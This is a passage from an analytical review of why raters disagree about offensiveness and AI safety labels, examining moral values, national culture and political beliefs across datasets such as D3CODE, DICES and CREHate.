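The researchers also asked other members of each group how they felt about the topics. Sentences tended to offend if they linked the friend to something the group disliked or separated the friend from something the group liked. A simple rule based on this pattern scored 70 out of 100 at predicting the verdicts, compared with 42 for always answering "not offensive" and 81 for a single member of the group. The last figure is slightly inflated because that person's own vote helped decide the verdict. The strength of feeling also mattered, as a link to something the group only mildly disliked seldom offended anyone.

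What the friend was supposed to have done also made a large difference. The table shows the percentage of sentences that each group found offensive:

| The friend... | Christians | Conservatives | Ecologically minded | Liberals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| does not do it | 5.7% | 6.2% | 5.2% | 6.7% |
| does it | 38.6% | 38.6% | 21.8% | 22.3% |
| encourages others to do it | 42.5% | 41.0% | 33.5% | 35.5% |
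| prevents others from doing it | 22.9% | 37.7% | 45.3% | 62.7% |

Hardly anyone minded hearing that a friend does not do something. Liberals objected most to hearing that a friend stops others from doing something, while Christians objected most to hearing that a friend encourages others to do it. Wiegand and colleagues take this as a sign that Christians and conservatives are more inclined to support bans, but that depends on what is being banned. A list with more topics that Christians dislike, such as pornography, will make them look comfortable with bans, and a list of topics such as private prisons might do the same for liberals.

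Some of the differences between groups must be chance, since each verdict comes from five people. When the researchers asked a second panel from each group to judge 200 of the sentences, the two panels' verdicts agreed with a kappa of at least 0.61. The correlation between Christians' and conservatives' judgements was 0.58. Kappa and correlation are not quite the same measure, but conservatives may predict Christians' verdicts nearly as well as another five Christians would.

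The study also measured group membership rather than values. A liberal may object to a remark about Fox News because of a moral principle or because the remark associates a friend with the other side.

### Does it all come down to harm?

Critics of moral foundations theory have attacked both its questionnaire and its central claim that there are several basic moral concerns. According to *Remapping the foundations of morality*, no published model of how answers to the first questionnaire fit together had matched the data well. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review, describes a study in 27 countries in which the five-part model did not work at all. But *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* reports support for the five foundations in 30 societies, although some statements were more strongly related to the foundations in some societies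 than in others.

Atari and colleagues, who include some of the theory's originators, designed the MFQ-2 in response, and the review reports that it performed better in 19 countries. Its scales still differ in reliability. In Argentina, for example, *The immorality of too much money* found an internal consistency of 0.86 for care and 0.68 for purity (1 would mean that answers to a scale's six statements always rise and fall together). Unreliable measurement makes a relationship look weaker than it is. Dividing each slope in Davani and colleagues' study by these figures raises purity from 0.05 to 0.07 and care from 0.14 to 0.16, so unreliability at this level can't explain why care has the larger slope.

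The list of foundations might also be incomplete. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* mentions proposals to add liberty, honour and ownership. Adding liberty would help researchers study raters, because the resident who defends the comment about new families may care most about free speech, which no current foundation covers. Defenders of the theory reply that they believe there are several moral concerns but have never committed to a fixed number.

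The more basic objection is that there is only one moral concern, harm. Davani and colleagues cite Gray, Schein and Ward, who argued in 2014 that "harmless wrongs" are a myth. In their view, people who judge an act to be wrong automatically see somebody suffering from it. A person who condemns an obscene joke about a saint may believe that it hurts believers, corrupts children or damages the joker's own soul. An apparent concern for purity would then be a concern about harm, and people would disagree because they have different beliefs about who gets hurt.

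People who think morality has several foundations can cite respondents to the first questionnaire who agreed that disgusting acts are wrong "even if no one is harmed". Atari and colleagues also note that care scores correlate with empathy, while purity scores correlate with disgust and religious attendance, which suggests two different concerns. A harm theorist can answer that people sense a victim even when they are told there is none. But if damage to souls and traditions counts as harm, it is hard to imagine a moral judgement that could prove the theory wrong.

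Ren and colleagues found that raters agreed less about whether a tweet expressed authority, loyalty or purity than about whether it expressed care or fairness. But much of this disagreement was consistent. A model that learned each rater's habits predicted individual purity labels much better than one that ignored who was rating (a score of 72.9 against 56.3), a larger improvement than for any other foundation. This fits the view that people have their own stable ideas of what is impure, and also the view that they have stable ideas of what does harm.

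The stronger result for care in D3CODE is only weak evidence for the harm theory. Most offensive comments attack people, so harm is the obvious concern, and purity might have mattered more in a collection of blasphemous jokes. The care score also measures how much a person cares about suffering in general, not how much suffering they expect a particular comment to cause. If the harm theory is right, raters disagree mainly because they see different victims, but raters who foresee the same harm can still disagree if there are several foundations, because one of them may also object to the obscenity or the disrespect. To tell which is right, researchers would have to ask raters who they think each comment hurts and how badly, then check whether purity or authority scores still predict the ratings of people who gave the same answer.

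## National culture: shared norms about religion, sexuality, authority and respect

A person's country could affect their ratings even if they share a foreigner's values. For example, two atheists might both see nothing wrong with a joke about a saint, but one grew up among devout families and knows the joke would start a quarrel at most dinner tables, while the other has never met anyone who would mind. If a rating form asks whether a comment would make someone leave a discussion, the first should say yes and the second no, although they might score the same on a questionnaire about moral values.

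The first atheist knows a norm, a shared expectation about what people may say and do. Norms determine which topics are taboo, so frank talk about sex is ordinary in one place and shocking in another. They also determine what counts as respect. Two people may care equally about respecting the elderly, but only one may come from a country where calling an old man by his first name is rude. People also learn from events around them which harms to expect, so a rumour about a religious minority looks more dangerous to a rater whose city has had religious riots.

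Some norms are also written into law. Of the 14 countries that *HatePRISM* (2025) compares, all except the United States regulate hate speech, and their definitions differ.

People distinguish their own values from their country's. In *Roles of values in the risk factors of passive suicide ideation*, young Americans rated the match between their own values and their friends' at 5.47, but the match with their country's values at 3.88. Young Japanese people's ratings were much closer, at 4.62 and 4.39. A rater could answer from either set of values, and most rating forms don't say which to use. The 21-country study behind D3CODE tried to separate the two, but had too few countries to do so.

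### The Inglehart-Welzel map and Hofstede's dimensions

To compare more than a handful of countries, researchers need some measure of how similar their cultures are. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel built one from the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about their beliefs since the early 1980s. Their map places each country on two axes:

- **Traditional versus secular-rational values.** According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), this axis measures how important religious doctrine is in a society. Traditional societies also put more weight on deference to authority and on family ties, and are less accepting of divorce and abortion.
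- **Survival versus self-expression values.** Societies at the survival end put economic and physical security first and tend to have less trust in outsiders. Those at the other end give individuals more independence from their relatives, and are more tolerant of foreigners and of gay people.

The two axes account for more than 70% of the differences between countries on ten survey questions. That figure describes national averages, not differences between individuals. Countries with similar positions and histories form cultural zones, which don't always follow geography. The Latin American zone, for example, includes the Philippines.

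The map suggests that countries will differ more in what offends people than in how easily people take offence. An insult to a church is likely to bother people more in traditional societies, and an insult to gay people is likely to bother them more in societies that value self-expression.

The main alternative comes from the researcher Geert Hofstede. As *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* recounts, he started from surveys that IBM gave its employees between 1967 and 1973, with questions about topics such as stress and the kind of manager they preferred. He derived four dimensions from the answers: power distance, individualism, masculinity and uncertainty avoidance. Long-term orientation and indulgence came later. Power distance, the extent to which people with less power accept and expect inequality, is the dimension closest to norms about authority.

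Inglehart's samples represented whole populations, while Hofstede's original sample was one company's staff. The World Values Survey is also repeated in waves across countries, which is one reason Saakyan and colleagues chose the map for their study of safety ratings. The two systems overlap, though, because Hofstede's two later dimensions drew partly on the World Values Survey, according to *Religiosity, neutrality, fairness, skepticism, and societal tranquility*.

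Critics object that the map treats cultures as fixed and stigmatises poorer countries. The World Values Survey gives this criticism some support by describing movement towards the map's secular, self-expressive corner as an "emancipatory moral progression".

### Does culture add anything to age, gender and ethnicity?

Saakyan and colleagues looked for safety datasets that recorded both raters' demographic traits and where the raters came from. Of 1,062 candidate records, only eight qualified, and only three of those covered more than ten countries.

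As the earlier comparison of group shares showed, cultural zone and demographic traits each explain about 5% of the stable differences between raters. These could have been the same 5%, because ethnicity and country overlap. Saakyan and colleagues therefore added cultural zone to a model that already contained the demographic traits:

| Dataset | What people judged | Further reduction in rater variance | Significant improvement? |
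|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in AI-generated images | 18.5% | Yes |
| DICES | Safety of chatbot conversations | 6.5% | Yes |
| D3CODE | Offensiveness of comments | 4.8% | Yes |
| Severity | Seriousness of online harms | 3.2% | Yes |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 2.1% | No |
| CREHate | Hate speech | 1.1% | Yes |
| PRISM | Safety of the rater's own chatbot conversations | 1.1% | Yes |
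| DIVE | Safety of AI-generated images | None (a rise of 0.3%) | No |

Zone improved the model in six of the eight datasets, and the average reduction was 4.64%. Half of that average comes from CulturalFrames, and without it the average falls to about 2.7%. In CulturalFrames, raters from each culture judged their own set of images, so if one culture's images contained more stereotypes, its raters would look stricter. PRISM has a similar problem, because people rated only their own conversations and may have asked about different things.

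DIVE suggests why zone might not improve predictions of ratings. Its raters lived in Britain or the United States but were born in 50 countries. Zone of birth predicted their ratings when it was the only trait in the model, but not when the model also included age, gender and ethnicity. Ethnicity may already have carried most of the information about birthplace.

The effect of demographic traits also varied between zones in D3CODE, the only dataset that balanced age and gender within each zone. For example, women might be stricter than men of the same age in one zone but no different in another. The other datasets may have been too small or too unbalanced to show this.

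All these models compare how strict people from each zone are on average, so they can miss cases where two zones are equally strict about different comments. Saakyan and colleagues looked for such cases by examining individual items.

### A comment about the Catholic Church

Researchers divided a cultural map of countries into four quadrants, according to whether a country's values are traditional or secular and whether they emphasize survival or self-expression. They counted an item as culturally sensitive if a majority in exactly one quadrant would probably call it unsafe. A developer who recruited no raters from that quadrant would label the item safe.

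One such item in D3CODE is a comment that begins "Disgusting!" and asks how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church will need "to wise up". None of the eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries found it offensive, but all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did. (Any rating above the lowest point of the scale counted as unsafe.)

Eight people can't show exactly what share of a quadrant would object, so the method starts by treating every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If *k* of *n* raters object, the updated estimate of the share *θ* follows a Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*) distribution, a curve that gets narrower as more people answer. The area of the curve above one half is the probability that a majority would object:

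| Quadrant | Objections | Distribution | Probability that a majority would object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular, self-expression | 0 of 8 | Beta(1, 9) | 0.5⁹ ≈ 0.002 |
| Traditional, self-expression | 5 of 5 | Beta(6, 1) | 1 − 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.984 |

The sensitivity score is the probability that only the second quadrant would object, which for these two quadrants is 0.984 × (1 − 0.002) ≈ 0.98. Any other quadrant with enough raters contributes a factor like (1 − 0.002). The method flags an item if its score exceeds 0.5, so it flags this comment.

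Saakyan and colleagues see the comment as an example of the traditional side's reverence for religious institutions. This is plausible, but the five raters may have been Catholics who disliked an attack on their church. To show a national norm, we would want evidence that non-Catholics from the same countries objected too.

Another flagged item, from CREHate, congratulates Uganda on fighting "violent homosexuality". Eleven of 15 raters in the secular, self-expressive quadrant called it hateful, compared with one of five in the secular, survival quadrant. The map's second axis would predict this difference.

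### How many items are culturally sensitive?

The method flagged an average of 10.5% of items across six datasets. Saakyan and colleagues conclude that a rater pool without enough cultural variety could miss about 10% of unsafe items, but the figure is a share of all the items tested, not of the unsafe ones. A developer would also miss a flagged item only by leaving out the quadrant that objected to it. On the other hand, the count excludes items that two quadrants find unsafe and the others don't, and a developer could miss those too.

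A bigger problem is that small panels often disagree by chance. Only quadrants with at least three raters count, so three are enough. If two of three raters in one quadrant object, the estimated probability that a majority of that group would object is 11/16. If none of three object in the other quadrant, the probability is 1/16. The score is then 11/16 × (1 − 1/16) ≈ 0.64, so two objections are enough to flag the item.

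Saakyan and colleagues tried different cut-offs but did not compare their rate with what chance would produce. A rough comparison is possible. Suppose that culture makes no difference, and that 30% of the people in every quadrant would object to every item. The method would still flag some of them:

| Cut-off for the score | Flagged in the six datasets | By chance, two panels of three | By chance, panels of eight and five |
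|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.5% | 17% | 13% |
| 0.7 | 3.4% | 2% | 3% |

Chance alone could therefore produce rates close to the published ones, including most of the drop at the stricter cut-off. This depends on how contested the items are. With panels of eight and five, the chance rate at the lower cut-off is about 1% if a tenth of people object to each item, and 23% if half do. D3CODE includes many comments because people were likely to disagree about them, so its chance rate could realistically be high.

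Chance probably doesn't explain all of this disagreement. In D3CODE, 289 comments drew objections from only the traditional, survival quadrant and 126 from only the secular, self-expressive quadrant, although each quadrant had enough raters for about 4,400 comments. If their panels were equally large, chance would not favour either quadrant. In DICES, about 52 people rated each conversation, which reduces the effect of chance, but 13.1% of conversations still drew objections from only one country's raters (107 from Indian raters alone and 23 from American raters alone). However, the dataset has only 119 raters, so a few unusually strict people could have affected many conversations.

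Shuffling the raters between quadrants at random and running the method again would show how many items it flags by chance. Each rater should keep all their ratings when moved, so that a strict rater stays strict in the new quadrant.

### Five English-speaking countries

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) describes CREHate, a dataset in which people from Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States judged whether 1,580 English posts were hate speech. Five people from each country rated each post, and the majority answer became the country's label. Lee, Jung and colleagues also compared their results with random groups.

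All five countries agreed on 56.2% of the posts. Among pairs, Australia and Britain agreed most often (83.7%), and Singapore and South Africa least often (74.0%). Lee and colleagues then drew two random groups of five from the 25 ratings of each post, ignoring nationality, and repeated this 100,000 times. The random groups agreed on 81% of posts on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Agreement between Singapore and South Africa was more than eight standard deviations below that average.

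This figure is large because having so many posts makes the standard deviation small. Two random groups disagree on about 19% of posts and two countries on about 21%, so most of the disagreement between countries is what any two panels of five would show. If five random panels split in the same proportions as the five countries did, they would all agree on about 60% of posts, slightly above the countries' 56.2%.

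Even the remaining difference may partly reflect which individuals were sampled. Singapore had only 103 raters, who gave about 77 ratings each, and the random groups mixed individual ratings instead of keeping each rater's ratings together. Saakyan and colleagues analysed CREHate with a model that accounted for differences between individual raters. Adding cultural zone alone did not significantly improve the model (*p* = 0.203), but adding it after demographic traits did (*p* = 0.008). Their zones grouped Australia, Britain and the United States together, so the analysis did not test for differences between those three countries.

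The raters from different countries also differed in how they were recruited, their age and their race. Lee and colleagues recruited Americans through one online marketplace, Singaporeans through another, and everyone else through a third. About 73% of the South African raters were in their twenties, compared with 3% of the Americans. All the Singaporean raters were Asian, 77% of the South Africans were Black and 89% of the British were white. Any of these differences could cause a gap between two countries' ratings.

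To find out why the labels differed, two of the researchers examined 400 of the 692 posts on which countries disagreed. They attributed 44.3% of the disagreement to ambiguity and 37.5% to subjectivity. Sarcasm was the most common specific reason, as in the British post "Gays have cards? are they sparkly?" Raters' personal opinions on divisive topics were the second most common. Some posts lacked information that foreigners would need, such as one mentioning the repeal of "377A", a Singaporean law against sex between men. Agreement between pairs of countries was lower for the posts collected from Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa (76%) than for those from an existing, mostly American collection (80%).

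These explanations are guesses by outside readers, since nobody asked the raters what they had understood. If the guesses are right, some apparent differences in national norms are differences in how raters interpreted the posts. For example, a Singaporean and a South African may both object to mockery of gay people and disagree only about whether a post is mocking them.

### How eight countries rank harms

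Another way to compare countries is to ask people about kinds of harm instead of particular posts. In *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam. Each person considered 33 of 66 kinds of harmful content, from clickbait to terrorism, and said how much they would fine the person who posted it and how much Facebook should spend to remove it. Jiang and colleagues averaged these amounts and ranked the harms within each country, so that countries could be compared even if people in some of them tend to give higher numbers.

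Countries ranked the harms similarly overall. Correlations between pairs of countries ranged from 0.63 for Egypt and Vietnam to 0.89 for India and the Philippines, where 1 means an identical order. Countries agreed most about the worst and the mildest harms. Clickbait came last or second to last everywhere, while harms to vulnerable groups such as children tended to rank near the top.

Countries disagreed more about harms in the middle of the severity ranking. Sexual content had a median rank of 21.5 in Egypt and 43.5 in Vietnam (1 is the most severe). Marijuana sales ranked high in severity in Vietnam and Indonesia and low in Brazil and the United States. For 18 of the 66 harms, the highest and lowest national ranks were at least 33 places apart. The largest gap was 45 places, for both sexualised content about minors and images of self-injury.

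Harms in the middle of the ranking should shift somewhat between countries by chance, because each country's average for a harm came from only about 100 people and the averages are close together. On the curve that Jiang and colleagues fitted to the American answers, each harm is about 3% more severe than the one ranked below it, so a 10% error in an average would move a harm about three places. But a 45-place gap on that curve is a nearly fourfold difference in severity, which is hard to attribute to chance.

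Countries may rank harms differently for reasons other than their norms. Jiang and colleagues took the list of harms from the rules of social media companies and had the survey translated from English, so people in different countries may not have pictured the same thing for each harm. They say they have no evidence for why the rankings differ, and warn against explaining the differences with cultural stereotypes.

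Their survey, which is the "Severity" dataset in Saakyan and colleagues' analysis, also provides a comparison for the 10% figure. It has about 740 ratings for each harm, and the method flagged only two of the 66 harms (3%). Chance should matter much less with panels that large. The comparison isn't conclusive, because broad kinds of harm may divide cultures less than individual comments do.

### A country is not a culture

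Most of these studies use nationality, birthplace or country of residence as a measure of culture. *Cultures and Persons* notes that researchers compare nations largely because national averages are easy to compute and to set beside figures such as national wealth. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that Singapore has Chinese, Malay and Indian communities whose members may disagree about what is hateful, and a single national label hides such disagreement.

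Differences within countries are also much larger than those between them. *A New Way to Look at the Data* cites findings that personality and values vary 9 to 15 times as much within countries as between them. If so, country accounts for only about 6–10% of the variation in people's values. The ratio for offensiveness ratings in D3CODE is similar, at about 11.

This is a strong argument against guessing a person's values from their nationality, but a weaker one against the idea of national norms, because people can know a norm without sharing the values behind it. The atheist, for example, knows that the joke about the saint will cause a quarrel. A study could test this by asking each rater whether a comment offends them and whether it would offend most people in their country. If norms are shared, people from the same country should agree more on the second question than on the first. For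 DIVE, Saakyan and colleagues used raters' answers about harm to themselves, so their result is only weak evidence of what raters thought their compatriots would find harmful.

In PRISM, zones based on country of birth predicted safety ratings slightly better than zones based on country of residence, which suggests that people keep some of the norms they grew up with. But most people live in the country where they were born, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

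Even within one country, there may be no single norm to learn. *Worldwide divergence of values* gives the example of the United States, where citizens might disagree widely because liberals and conservatives hold very different values. An American asked what would offend "most people" may have to decide whether to answer with liberals or conservatives in mind.

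## Political beliefs: free speech, prejudice and loyalty to one's side

Liberals and conservatives can live on the same street, know the same norms and still disagree about whether "before the new families moved in" is offensive. Politics could produce this disagreement in three ways. A resident may believe that words seldom do real harm, or that people should be free to say hurtful things anyway. She may dislike immigrants. Or she may judge the comment less harshly because its writer campaigns for her party.

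Changing the comment would help to tell these apart. The resident who dislikes immigrants might judge it more harshly if it complained about rich retirees instead, and the loyal resident might do so if the writer campaigned for the other party. Someone who thinks words are mostly harmless should be lenient every time. Datasets rarely contain such matched versions, so researchers usually compare people's ratings with their answers to questions about their beliefs.

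### Racist beliefs and anti-Black posts

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, made this comparison in two studies. (Sap also led the 2019 dialect experiment.) In the first, 641 Americans rated 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were, on scales up to 5. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English (AAE) and five contained swearing, with no overlap between the three kinds. Participants then answered questions about their beliefs. The correlations with their average ratings of the anti-Black posts were:

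| Belief or trait | Rated offensive | Rated racist |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Altruism | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Conservatism | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| Empathy | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | −0.24 |
| Belief in correct English | −0.15 | −0.17 |

The raters' own race mattered much less than their racist beliefs. Black raters gave the anti-Black posts an average offensiveness rating of 3.85 and white raters 3.59, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations. Because only 13% of participants were Black, this gap is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.10. Squaring the correlations shows that race accounts for about 1% of the variation in ratings and racist beliefs for about 26%. Race would still account for only about 2% if half the participants had been Black. The analysis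 used one average rating per person, so it does not repeat the mistake in the original POPQUORN analysis.

The link with racist beliefs is probably stronger because of the choice of posts. One post reads "I don't get government benefits just for being white", and one statement used to measure racist beliefs is that minorities have gained more economically than they deserve. Someone who agrees with that statement holds much the same opinion as the writer of the post, and people seldom find their own opinions offensive.

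The second study was closer to how developers build a dataset. It had 173 participants and 571 posts, of which 113 were anti-Black. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black people rated each post. For anti-Black posts, the regression coefficients were:

| Belief | Rated offensive | Rated racist |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.13 | −0.19 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.12 (just short of significant) | 0.15 |
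| Support for free offensive speech | Not significant | −0.14 (just short of significant) |

Conservatism had no significant relationship with either rating.

These regression coefficients are much smaller than the first study's correlations, but the two are on the same scale only if both scores are standardised. The first study also averaged each person's ratings of five posts, which reduces the effect of their reactions to particular posts. If a share *ρ* of the variation comes from stable differences between raters, averaging five ratings multiplies a correlation by √(5/(1 + 4*ρ*)). With *ρ* at a quarter, as in POPQUORN, the factor is 1.58, so the correlation of −0.51 would be about −0.32 for single ratings.

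The second study also measured each belief with one question instead of several. If this reduced the reliability of the measure from 0.85 to, say, 0.5, the correlation would shrink further, to about −0.25. The posts may explain some of the remaining difference, because they were more varied and could contain slurs, which many people condemn whatever their politics.

### Prejudice or conservatism?

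The questions about racist beliefs come from the Modern Racism Scale, which the psychologist John McConahay published in 1986. People rate how much they agree with statements, for example that discrimination is no longer a problem in the United States or that minorities are too demanding in their push for equal rights. Few people will openly admit to racism, so the scale measures it indirectly, through resentment and denial of inequality.

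Critics object that the scale partly measures conservatism. Someone who opposes government help for any group, or distrusts the news media in general, may agree with several of the statements without disliking minorities. The correlation between racist beliefs and conservatism in the first study was 0.70, so the two share about half their variation. Defenders reply that prejudice and conservatism can be correlated without being the same thing, and that the scale is useful if it predicts judgements about race better than general ideology does.

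The published correlations allow a rough test. A partial correlation estimates how closely *x* and *y* are related among people with the same *z*:

*r*ₓᵧ.𝓏 = (*r*ₓᵧ − *r*ₓ𝓏*r*ᵧ𝓏) / √((1 − *r*ₓ𝓏²)(1 − *r*ᵧ𝓏²))

Controlling for conservatism, the partial correlation between racist beliefs and offensiveness ratings of anti-Black posts is (−0.513 + 0.703 × 0.374) / 0.66 ≈ −0.38. Controlling for racist beliefs, the partial correlation between conservatism and those ratings is −0.02. Among equally conservative people, those who scored higher on the racist beliefs scale therefore tended to rate the posts as less offensive, while conservatism predicted almost nothing among people with the same racist beliefs score.

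This suggests that the scale measures more than general conservatism, but it doesn't prove that the rest is hostility. Self-described politics is a coarse measure, so the scale may pick up conservative opinions about racial policy that self-descriptions miss. The overlap between the statements and the posts could also produce this result. A better test would use posts that insult Black people without making a political argument. Of the five posts, the closest to this is "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference".

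### Free speech as a principle

A consistent defender of free speech could call a post vile and still want it to stay up, so it is not obvious why support for free speech should go with lower ratings of offensiveness. Raters might give a post a lower rating than they think it deserves because they expect a high one to get it removed.

A general tolerance for offensive speech should apply to every kind of offensive post, but in the first study support for free speech was not significantly related to ratings of swearing. In the second study, supporters of free speech rated posts in African American English as *more* racist (a coefficient of 0.22), which general tolerance can't easily explain. Support for free speech also correlates with racist beliefs (0.57). Among people with the same level of racist beliefs, the correlation between support for free speech and offensiveness ratings of anti-Black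 posts weakens from −0.39 to about −0.14.

The association with the belief that hate speech does harm shrinks in the same way, from 0.45 to 0.14. Both beliefs may still have some influence of their own, but much of the apparent disagreement about speech in general may be about race.

Support for free speech in the abstract is too common to explain much of the disagreement among raters. Good Authority's *What we learned about free speech in 2025* reports that 74% of Americans in one survey called it a core value. It also describes research in which people across the political spectrum wanted to suppress statements they saw as harmful or false. Two people who both believe in free speech can therefore disagree about a post because only one of them thinks it will hurt anybody.

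### When conservatives are stricter

Conservatives were stricter than liberals about some posts. In the first study, they rated swearing as somewhat more offensive (a correlation of 0.17), and traditionalism was more strongly associated with these ratings (0.25). For posts in African American English (AAE), conservatism had a correlation of only 0.08 with racism ratings, just short of significance, and no significant relationship with offensiveness ratings. In the second study, both relationships were significant, with coefficients of 0.14 for offensiveness and 0.21 for racism.

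The difference is probably because the AAE posts in the second study could contain swearing and slurs. Swearing could explain the higher offensiveness ratings, but probably not the higher racism ratings, since conservatives in the first study did not find swearing more racist. Slurs better explain the racism ratings. The coefficient for racism rose to 0.47 for posts containing the n-word in the spelling that many Black speakers have reclaimed. Sap and colleagues suggest that some people regard any mention of race as racist. Conservatives may also judge the word the same way whoever uses it, while liberals make an exception for Black speakers.

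Conservatism can therefore go with lower ratings of some posts and higher ratings of others, and these effects may cancel out in a mixed dataset. This could be one reason Maurer and colleagues found no effect of ideology on its own in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus.

Attitudes associated with the political right can also pull in opposite directions on the same posts. Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, had 43 people in Britain label 1,600 posts as sexist or misogynistic, or not. They measured three attitudes:

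- **Right-wing authoritarianism** is a leaning towards tradition and cultural conservatism. Raters who scored high had 13.6 times the odds of applying the label, compared with moderate scorers.
- **Social dominance orientation** is approval of some groups ranking above others. High scorers had 0.18 times the odds.
- **Hostile neosexism** includes the belief that feminism has put men at an unfair disadvantage. High scorers had 0.21 times the odds.

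Jiang and colleagues connect authoritarianism with "benevolent" sexism, which seems favourable to women but confines them to traditional roles. Someone who thinks men should protect women may be quick to object to an insult to a woman. People who score high on the other two attitudes may agree with the posts.

This is only a plausible idea, because the sample was too small to establish it. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio for high authoritarianism runs from about 2 to 89, and raters with very high scores did not differ significantly from those with moderate scores. Agreement among the raters was also barely above chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.02), so some of them may have been careless. However, the model included a rater effect, and the three results remained significant after a correction for multiple tests.

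A filter's scores may match some raters' beliefs better than others'. Sap and colleagues compared toxicity scores from Perspective API with the ratings in their second study. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low (*p* = 0.056 for the difference). They conclude that the tool seems to underestimate anti-Black content much as the high scorers do. But a correlation only shows whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so a tool could score every post far too low and still correlate perfectly with the ratings. If the low scorers gave nearly all the posts the top rating, their ratings would also vary too little to correlate strongly with anything.

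### A football game and a protest

Psychologists have shown the same film to people on opposing sides to study whether loyalty changes what they see, which can't be determined from questionnaires about beliefs.

The first well-known example is *They Saw a Game* (Hastorf and Cantril, 1954), a study of a rough American football game between Dartmouth and Princeton in 1951. Princeton's star quarterback broke his nose in the game, and a Dartmouth player broke his leg. Hastorf and Cantril showed students from both universities a film of the game and asked them to note every rule violation. According to Rauner Library's *No Such "Thing" as a "Game"* (2024), Dartmouth students counted about four by each team, while Princeton students counted about four by their own team and nearly ten by Dartmouth.

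Princeton and Dartmouth students agreed about Princeton's fouls and disagreed only about Dartmouth's. Either Princeton students exaggerated Dartmouth's fouls or Dartmouth students overlooked them, and without neutral viewers it is hard to know which. Loyalty may not have been the only difference between the groups, since the student newspapers had already published rival accounts of the game.

Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, in *They Saw a Protest* (2012), avoided this problem by varying what viewers believed about a film. About 200 Americans acted as jurors and watched a video of a demonstration. The police said they had broken it up because the demonstrators were threatening people and blocking a building, but the demonstrators denied doing either. Half the participants, chosen at random, were told that the protest was against abortion, outside a clinic, and the rest that it was against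 the ban on openly gay people in the military, outside a recruitment centre. The Cultural Cognition Project, which ran the study, edited the video from footage of a real demonstration and checked in advance that viewers would accept either story.

The researchers sorted people by worldview on two scales, which FIRE's *Study Shows that Ideology Affects Perception of Whether Speech Is Threatening* explains. Egalitarians reject traditional social hierarchies, and individualists reject the imposition of communal norms. The percentages who saw the demonstrators blocking pedestrians were:

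| Worldview | Believed it was an abortion clinic | Believed it was a recruitment centre |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian and individualist | 76% | 45% |
| Hierarchical and communitarian | 39% | 74% |
| Egalitarian and communitarian | 56% | 35% |
| Hierarchical and individualist | 62% | 83% |

Each group was more likely to see blocking when it would be expected to oppose the cause. If the 200 people were spread evenly over the eight combinations, the shifts in the first two rows would each be more than two standard errors. Each of the other two shifts, taken alone, could be due to chance. Everyone watched the same video and was randomly assigned the story they heard, so different knowledge of the event can't explain the results.

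Even so, loyalty doesn't decide everything. In *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?* (2009), a predecessor to *They Saw a Protest*, 1,350 Americans watched a video of a police car chase from a US Supreme Court case. Opinions differed sharply along cultural and ideological lines, but a majority agreed with the Court on the main issues.

### Seeing differently or answering differently

A person who says the demonstrators blocked nobody may really have seen it that way. Or she may have seen some blocking and denied it to help her side win the case. She may also have decided that briefly standing in somebody's way didn't count, since "blocking" is a flexible word.

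Paying people for correct answers can help separate sincere belief from support for one's side. In experiments published in 2015, the political scientists Bullock, Gerber, Hill and Huber asked factual questions about politics. Small payments for correct answers, and for admitting ignorance, sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. Some of the gap therefore comes from people who give answers that favor their party even though they know the right answer or know that they don't know it.

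That result may not carry over to the protest video, where people had to interpret what they saw rather than remember facts about politics. Payment might have less effect on an interpretation that forms before the viewer thinks about how to answer.

Researchers also can't pay raters for correct ratings of offensiveness, because there is no correct answer. They could instead pay for accurate predictions of how others will respond, such as what share of Republicans would find a post offensive. If a Democrat predicts accurately but rates the post very differently herself, she understands how Republicans read it and rejects their judgement. If she predicts badly, she may not have noticed what Republicans see in it. Neither result would show whether her own rating is sincere.

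Raters have more reason to exaggerate in favour of their own side if they believe their ratings will help decide which posts stay online. Those who don't know what the ratings are for have less reason to exaggerate, but their sincere judgements may still favour their side.

### Judging a chatbot's politics

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to see ChatGPT as biased against their own party. When people were warned that ChatGPT was biased against their party, both Republicans and Democrats became more likely to believe it was, and the difference between them was no longer statistically significant.

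Republicans could be showing loyalty to their side, but they could also be right. For *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers gave ChatGPT statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters and then asked it eight other questions. When users had revealed nothing about their politics, its answers were most like those it gave left-leaning users. This supports the Republicans' view, although eight questions are a narrow test and the default answers might still be accurate.

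People's impressions of a chatbot's politics are unreliable. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), participants talked to a chatbot that was labelled Democratic or Republican and meant to agree or disagree with them. Afterwards, 73% described its stance as the researchers had intended, but the share ranged from 54% to 97% across conditions. Some people may have heard what the party label led them to expect, or the chatbot may not have expressed the intended stance clearly in some conditions.

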